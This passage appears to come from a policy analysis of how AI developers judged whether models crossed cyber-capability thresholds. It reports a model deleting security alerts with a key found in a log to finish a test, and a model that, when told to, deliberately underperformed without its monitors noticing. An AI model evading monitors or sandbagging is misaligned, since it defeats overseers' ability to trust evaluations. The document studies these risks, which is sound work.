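| The model doesn't get skilled people much further | Steered attempts by the relevant kinds of attacker, compared with their results without the model | Experts who succeed much more often, or much faster, with the model |
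| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Versions that don't refuse, fine-tuning, and logs open to independent review | A better set-up that solves tasks the model had failed |
| The model was not sandbagging | Similar results after fine-tuning, and no sign of a sudden jump in capability across the model's family | A jump in scores when the test looks more like real use |
| The remaining uncertainty is acceptable | A stated margin between the test results and the threshold | Attackers who get more from the model than the margin allows |

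An uplift criterion requires the claim about skilled people. That claim is optional for a pure autonomy criterion, but steered attempts are still useful there because they limit *A* as well as *J*.

It is especially difficult to show that the tests cover the right attacks for OpenAI's novel-attack condition. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, and propose that developers watch for them after release, revise the argument if one appears, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly. This isn't enough for Critical, which requires safeguards during development, before release. A developer could instead show that the model fails against hardened targets even when given a known strategy that would work. Such a model is unlikely to succeed when it has to invent a strategy, though this isn't certain.

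Small doubts about each claim also add up. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 74% sure that all six are true. Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, but suggest that assigning probabilities would be more accurate. The developer should also specify which changes would require it to review the argument, such as better agent software, cheaper computing or a fine-tuned version of the model.

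A developer that can't make this argument can still act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It took these steps more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

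## What did the developers rely on when they judged actual models?

Developers usually explain their judgements in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI gives detailed reasons for its cyber ratings in its cards, and almost all the evidence it cites there comes from models acting alone.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement | Main evidence | Human help during the tests |
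|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Too many mistakes on autonomous tests | None |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Might be High | Passed all three sets of autonomous tests | None |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, but below Critical | Failed to write a complete browser exploit alone | None |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Might be Critical | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Not stated |
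| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | Working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system | Supervision, but no ideas or guidance |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Better results than Astra, with many new flaws in Firefox and Linux | Unclear |

### Three skills, three tests

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains why GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, fell below the High threshold. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required the attackers to find advanced exploits, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

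OpenAI tested each skill with a different set of exercises, which the model attempted alone. For exploits, it used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and measured how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. For complete attacks, it used its own cyber range, where a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 trials. For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in real web applications. The model had three attempts at each of 34 applications, without the source code or a description of the flaw, and OpenAI averaged the results so that every failure lowered the score.

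OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High because the tests were too easy in important respects. The capture-the-flag challenges had scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covered only web applications, and the cyber range had no defenders and less clutter than a network in actual use.

The claim that excellent results were necessary is harder to defend. People carried out the past attacks, so the incidents can show only which skills an attack takes, not that a model must have all three before it removes a bottleneck. A gang that is patient and well organised but can't write exploits needs only the first skill from a model. If High covers help to human attackers, as the words "including by" suggest, a model can reach High while failing two of the three tests.

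OpenAI avoided this problem by treating High as a threshold for automation. The definition restated in its card uses the phrase "including either by" to introduce two routes, automating whole attacks and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and OpenAI considered only incidents that fit one of them. On that reading, the three tests are reasonable requirements, although a model might still automate the discovery of flaws without being able to run a whole attack.

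The narrower reading mattered because failing one test was enough to keep a model below High. GPT-5.2-Codex failed on consistency, and OpenAI argued that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with large-scale attacks. That is true of a thousand unattended agents, but a person watching one agent can correct an occasional mistake.

An outside test of the same model suggests that such a person might have helped a lot. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual problems, particularly finding and exploiting flaws, but it couldn't complete an operation with several stages. Irregular found that the model had the individual techniques but couldn't reliably put them in order and adapt them as the operation went on. An experienced attacker could do that planning and adapting. Irregular also warned that testers might need other agent software and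 methods to find the model's upper limit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the decision to assume High

Seven weeks later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first time it had done so for cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model had passed all three tests, which OpenAI now called "canary thresholds". OpenAI said it therefore could not rule out that the model had the capability, but the card doesn't claim that the model was High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put it less carefully in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'".

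GPT-5.3-Codex improved unevenly on GPT-5.2-Codex. It did no better on capture-the-flag challenges, and it scored 90% rather than 87% on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. With three attempts at each of 34 applications, that is a difference of about three successes in 102 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 12 percentage points. OpenAI doesn't give the passing score. If CVE-Bench alone decided whether a model was consistent enough, the passing score was between 87% and 90%, and the difference between those two results could be due to chance.

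The range results were more impressive. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In a scenario called Binary Exploitation, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it worked and use that knowledge to break in. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI supplied the memory addresses that the exploit required, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them.

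That comparison also shows that the earlier models, which failed the scenario unaided, would have completed it with help from someone who could work out a few addresses. OpenAI counted the unaided failures when it rated those models and used the results with hints only to show how far GPT-5.3-Codex had advanced. The results with hints are more useful for an uplift criterion.

A recorded failure could also be a near miss. In EDR Evasion, where security software watches the network, GPT-5.3-Codex gained higher privileges but set off so many alerts that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model never completed the scenario, and the card records a failure. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%.

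Irregular's test results were less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at attacking simulated networks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws and 53% at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had placed below High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The two models used different agent software, which may explain the older model's lead. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex solved any challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks.

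The evidence therefore supported OpenAI's cautious wording but would not have supported a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. No test showed that the model could automate an attack on a "reasonably hardened" target, because most scenarios in the range had little or no active defence and the model failed the hardest evasion scenario. Nor did any test measure how much the model helped a person, although OpenAI says in the same card, when describing the threat, that AI uplift often works by reducing human, time or cost bottlenecks.

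OpenAI could act on weak evidence partly because the safeguards were fairly light. Anyone with an account could still use the model's cyber abilities by default, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

### GPT-5.6 below Critical

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but decided that it was not Critical. The model could find flaws and write parts of exploits, but OpenAI reported that it could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. OpenAI said that the model never combined them into a complete working exploit by itself "under the conditions tested".

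This evidence fits the wording of Critical, since both concern what the model does alone. But OpenAI inferred that the model did not cross the threshold from its failure in particular tests, and it admitted that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working exploits for 166 Linux kernel flaws with the research set-up that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Cyber. This shows how much more a model can achieve with another set-up than its first assessment suggested, but it doesn't show that the original rating was wrong, because the later work concerned a different target and people may have helped.

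The specialised version of the model is a harder test of the definition of Critical. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders to confirm exploits and do advanced research on flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI rated it High. Yet OpenAI's researchers had already used it to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could chain to escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) listed more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges, and three critical flaws in a popular database.

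GPT-5.6-Cyber may be the nearest real equivalent of the hypothetical expert-steered model, which multiplies researchers' output but finishes nothing alone. If OpenAI's researchers chose where it looked and redirected it when it got stuck, it does not meet the literal wording of the Critical threshold, however many flaws it helped them find.

### Astra

On the night of 6 August, after only a few days of internal tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI needed until 1 September to gather enough evidence to say that the model met it.

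OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two of the tests the company had used for the High threshold, the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. The main replacements were harder but also had problems. For example, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was probably partly due to memory. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used one from the following year.

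On Sandbox Bench, an internal test of software similar to what OpenAI uses to confine its models, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so the models are unlikely to have recalled them from training. But OpenAI describes the software as only a first layer of defence, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against hardened systems.

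The best evidence comes from OpenAI's "expert-led assessments". Experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary AI-assisted research, in which a person points the agent at a promising part of the software and steers it away from dead ends.

Astra received a goal, the target's source code, web access and ordinary research tools such as debuggers. It could run up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the problem. After 29 hours, it had a chain of exploits that took control of a browser and escaped its sandbox. The experts then discovered that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found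 several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control within 12 hours of starting.

The request to adapt the browser exploit is the only human contribution that might count as intervention. It indicated that Astra's first target was inadequate but gave no help with the attack, and OpenAI could have avoided the request by supplying the official release at the start. On any sensible reading, the tests meet the "without human intervention" requirement.

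It is less clear that Astra met the requirement for exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also had the zero-days that Astra found during other tests, and Irregular's results against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Together these make a reasonable case for "many", but the card does not show, for example, ten hardened systems that were each broken completely. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, nevertheless told reporters that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

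Differences in set-up may explain why Irregular, unlike OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested the model without internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access, its highest reasoning setting and dozens of subagents. Under the zero-day condition, OpenAI's successes should count for more than Irregular's failures, because the model's failure in one set-up doesn't disprove its success in another.

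There is less evidence that Astra met the novel-attack condition, which concerns a whole operation and a new strategy. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero seven months earlier. But the scenarios were simulated, and the results don't establish that Astra's strategies were new. OpenAI didn't need to show that they were, since meeting either condition is enough, and its summary of the finding closely follows the zero-day condition.

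OpenAI did not test how much Astra helped people attack computers, and its cyber assessment draws on no studies of human uplift. The biology assessment in the same card does draw on earlier laboratory studies of this kind, and OpenAI says further studies might change its precautionary High rating for biology. The omission did not affect Astra's Critical rating for cyber, because the model qualified by acting alone, but a study of people directing an earlier model might have revealed comparable danger.

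OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. Before the release, OpenAI had delayed some of its development and held back the largest training run for future versions until 28 August.

### GPT-6 Cyber, Firefox and Linux

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training for security work. When OpenAI released the model on 5 November 2026, it described the two research projects that found the 81 Firefox flaws and produced the 948 Linux kernel exploits.

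In the Linux work, the model identified 2,308 potential flaws and reproduced 1,726 of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) puts the number reproduced at 1,724. The project produced working exploits for 948 of the reproduced flaws, or about 55%. Each exploit let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

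Some of this evidence does not bear on the criterion. NDTV reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 exploits were not zero-days. The Firefox flaws are more severe on average, and the browser is well defended, but Bot Mutiny describes the output as evidence and reproducible tests. Such tests prove that a flaw exists, whereas the zero-day condition requires a working exploit.

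Published accounts don't make clear how much people steered the models. Help Net Security wrote that OpenAI's researchers "used the model" to find the Firefox flaws and develop the Linux exploits, and ITPro wrote that the model "helped develop" them. Researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber alongside other OpenAI models to build and check the exploits for another flaw, in a compression program called Brotli. These descriptions would fit a researcher who started an automated search and left it to run, or one who spent the day correcting it.

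The size of the project suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the work was automated. If each of the 948 exploits had needed an hour of a researcher's attention, the work would have taken one person about 24 weeks, or a team of ten about two and a half. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research harness, the software that runs a model through its tasks. Using a shared harness makes it more likely that the process was largely automatic. A count of the exploits produced with no person involved would show whether it was.

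The Critical rating doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical in tests that excluded human guidance, and it reported that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even counting only those that Astra didn't refuse. A stronger version of Astra is very likely Critical too. The Firefox and Linux results show what the model can do for researchers, and taken alone they are better evidence of uplift than of autonomy.

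Even as evidence of uplift, the Linux and Firefox figures lack a baseline without AI, although the Firefox figure is suggestive. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said that the browser had already been hardened with several generations of frontier models, so GPT-6 Cyber found flaws that other tools and people had repeatedly missed. All the Linux figures come from OpenAI, but Mozilla judged the severity of the Firefox flaws itself.

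### Gemini and the alert threshold

Google's cyber level instead concerns the harm that a model adds, but its decisions still begin with tests in which the model works alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 12 hard challenges, and it solved one. That result is compatible with a true average success rate of up to about 34% on challenges of that kind, so drawing a conclusion about uplift from such tests takes considerable judgement.

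The researchers were probably right that this model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It solved few of the challenges on reconnaissance and exploiting flaws, so it would have been little help to a professional at those stages. But it had a 40% success rate on evasion-related skills, which are scarce among attackers. A professional who needed help only with evasion might have gained something from the model, even though it failed most of the test.

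The inference gets weaker as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's cyber alert threshold, but Google judged that it had not reached the CCL. Google therefore had to argue that a model with strong scores still wouldn't add enough expected harm, which challenge scores alone can't show. Google's risk modelling for Gemini 3 Pro addressed part of this by considering how far the model could lower the cost of attacks. That is the right kind of quantity for an uplift criterion, provided the cost estimate isn't based on the model's success rate when working alone.

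High solo scores can help show that a model has reached Google's threshold, but a finding that it has not reached the threshold depends mainly on the risk modelling.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. It gave early access to Mozilla and other defenders so they could fix flaws first.

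A comparison with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, helps explain the decision. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox, most of which Mozilla fixed in version 148. People did a substantial part of this work. Anthropic's staff tried to confirm each bug, and Mozilla's engineers taught them which kinds of test case were worth submitting. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits as well, it succeeded in only two cases. Both exploits were crude and worked only with the browser's sandbox switched off.

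Mythos Preview produced 181 working Firefox exploits, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by the model in Firefox 150. Mozilla said that some hardened parts of the browser still resisted the model. The 271 flaws are not directly comparable with the 81 found by GPT-6 Cyber, which were all high-severity and came from a browser that Mozilla had spent another six months strengthening.

Mythos Preview probably would not have been Critical under OpenAI's definition. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, which falls well short of attacking hardened targets. Finding 271 flaws in one browser is also not the same as exploiting many systems. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating would have allowed wide release with safeguards. Anthropic restricted the model more severely than that, and didn't have to decide whether the danger came from what the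 model did alone or from what it did for a skilled user.

This counts in favour of Anthropic's flexibility. The jump from two exploits to 181 was a good reason for caution under either criterion, and a badly worded threshold might have led the company to conclude that it didn't need to act. But Anthropic also had no test it could fail, and its policy contained no cyber criterion for deciding when a model was safe enough for general release. With Claude Fable 5, it relied instead on filters that block particular uses.

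### Who has to prove what

A developer can strengthen its safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, or wait until it has shown that the model crossed it. The choice depends on how bad it would be to strengthen safeguards unnecessarily compared with strengthening them too late.

Let *q* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards, and *C* the cost of imposing them needlessly. Acting is better on average when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means when

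*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a threshold is 20 times as bad as applying safeguards needlessly, the developer should act as soon as *q* exceeds about 5%, which is close to acting unless it can rule out a crossing. Waiting until *q* reached 95% would make sense only if needless safeguards were 19 times as bad as a missed threshold, which would be hard to justify given the scale of harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

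Needless safeguards can hurt defenders, though, who lose time when a model refuses legitimate work, and attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the kernel's maintainers, which a blanket restriction on GPT-6 Cyber would have prevented. The case for acting early is stronger for safeguards that let vetted defenders keep access than for those that stop everyone.

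OpenAI acted before it had proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High or that Astra had reached Critical, but only after each model did very well on autonomous tests. It stated that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross Critical, largely because they had failed to do certain things alone. Such failures at least concern the capability that matters for Critical. But if the danger at High is that the model helps a skilled attacker, they leave *q* almost unchanged. In that case, a rule of acting unless High is ruled out would have required OpenAI to test GPT-5.2-Codex with people.

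Google's alert threshold puts the burden of proof in between, because Google can still conclude after an alert that the model is far from the CCL. At OpenAI, passing the canary tests was enough for GPT-5.3-Codex to be treated as High, with no second stage in which the company could decide otherwise.

Low scores may also become less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, and underperforming could hardly explain its high cyber scores. But if a later model of the same kind scored poorly, OpenAI would have to show that the model had not underperformed deliberately before using the score to rule out a dangerous capability.
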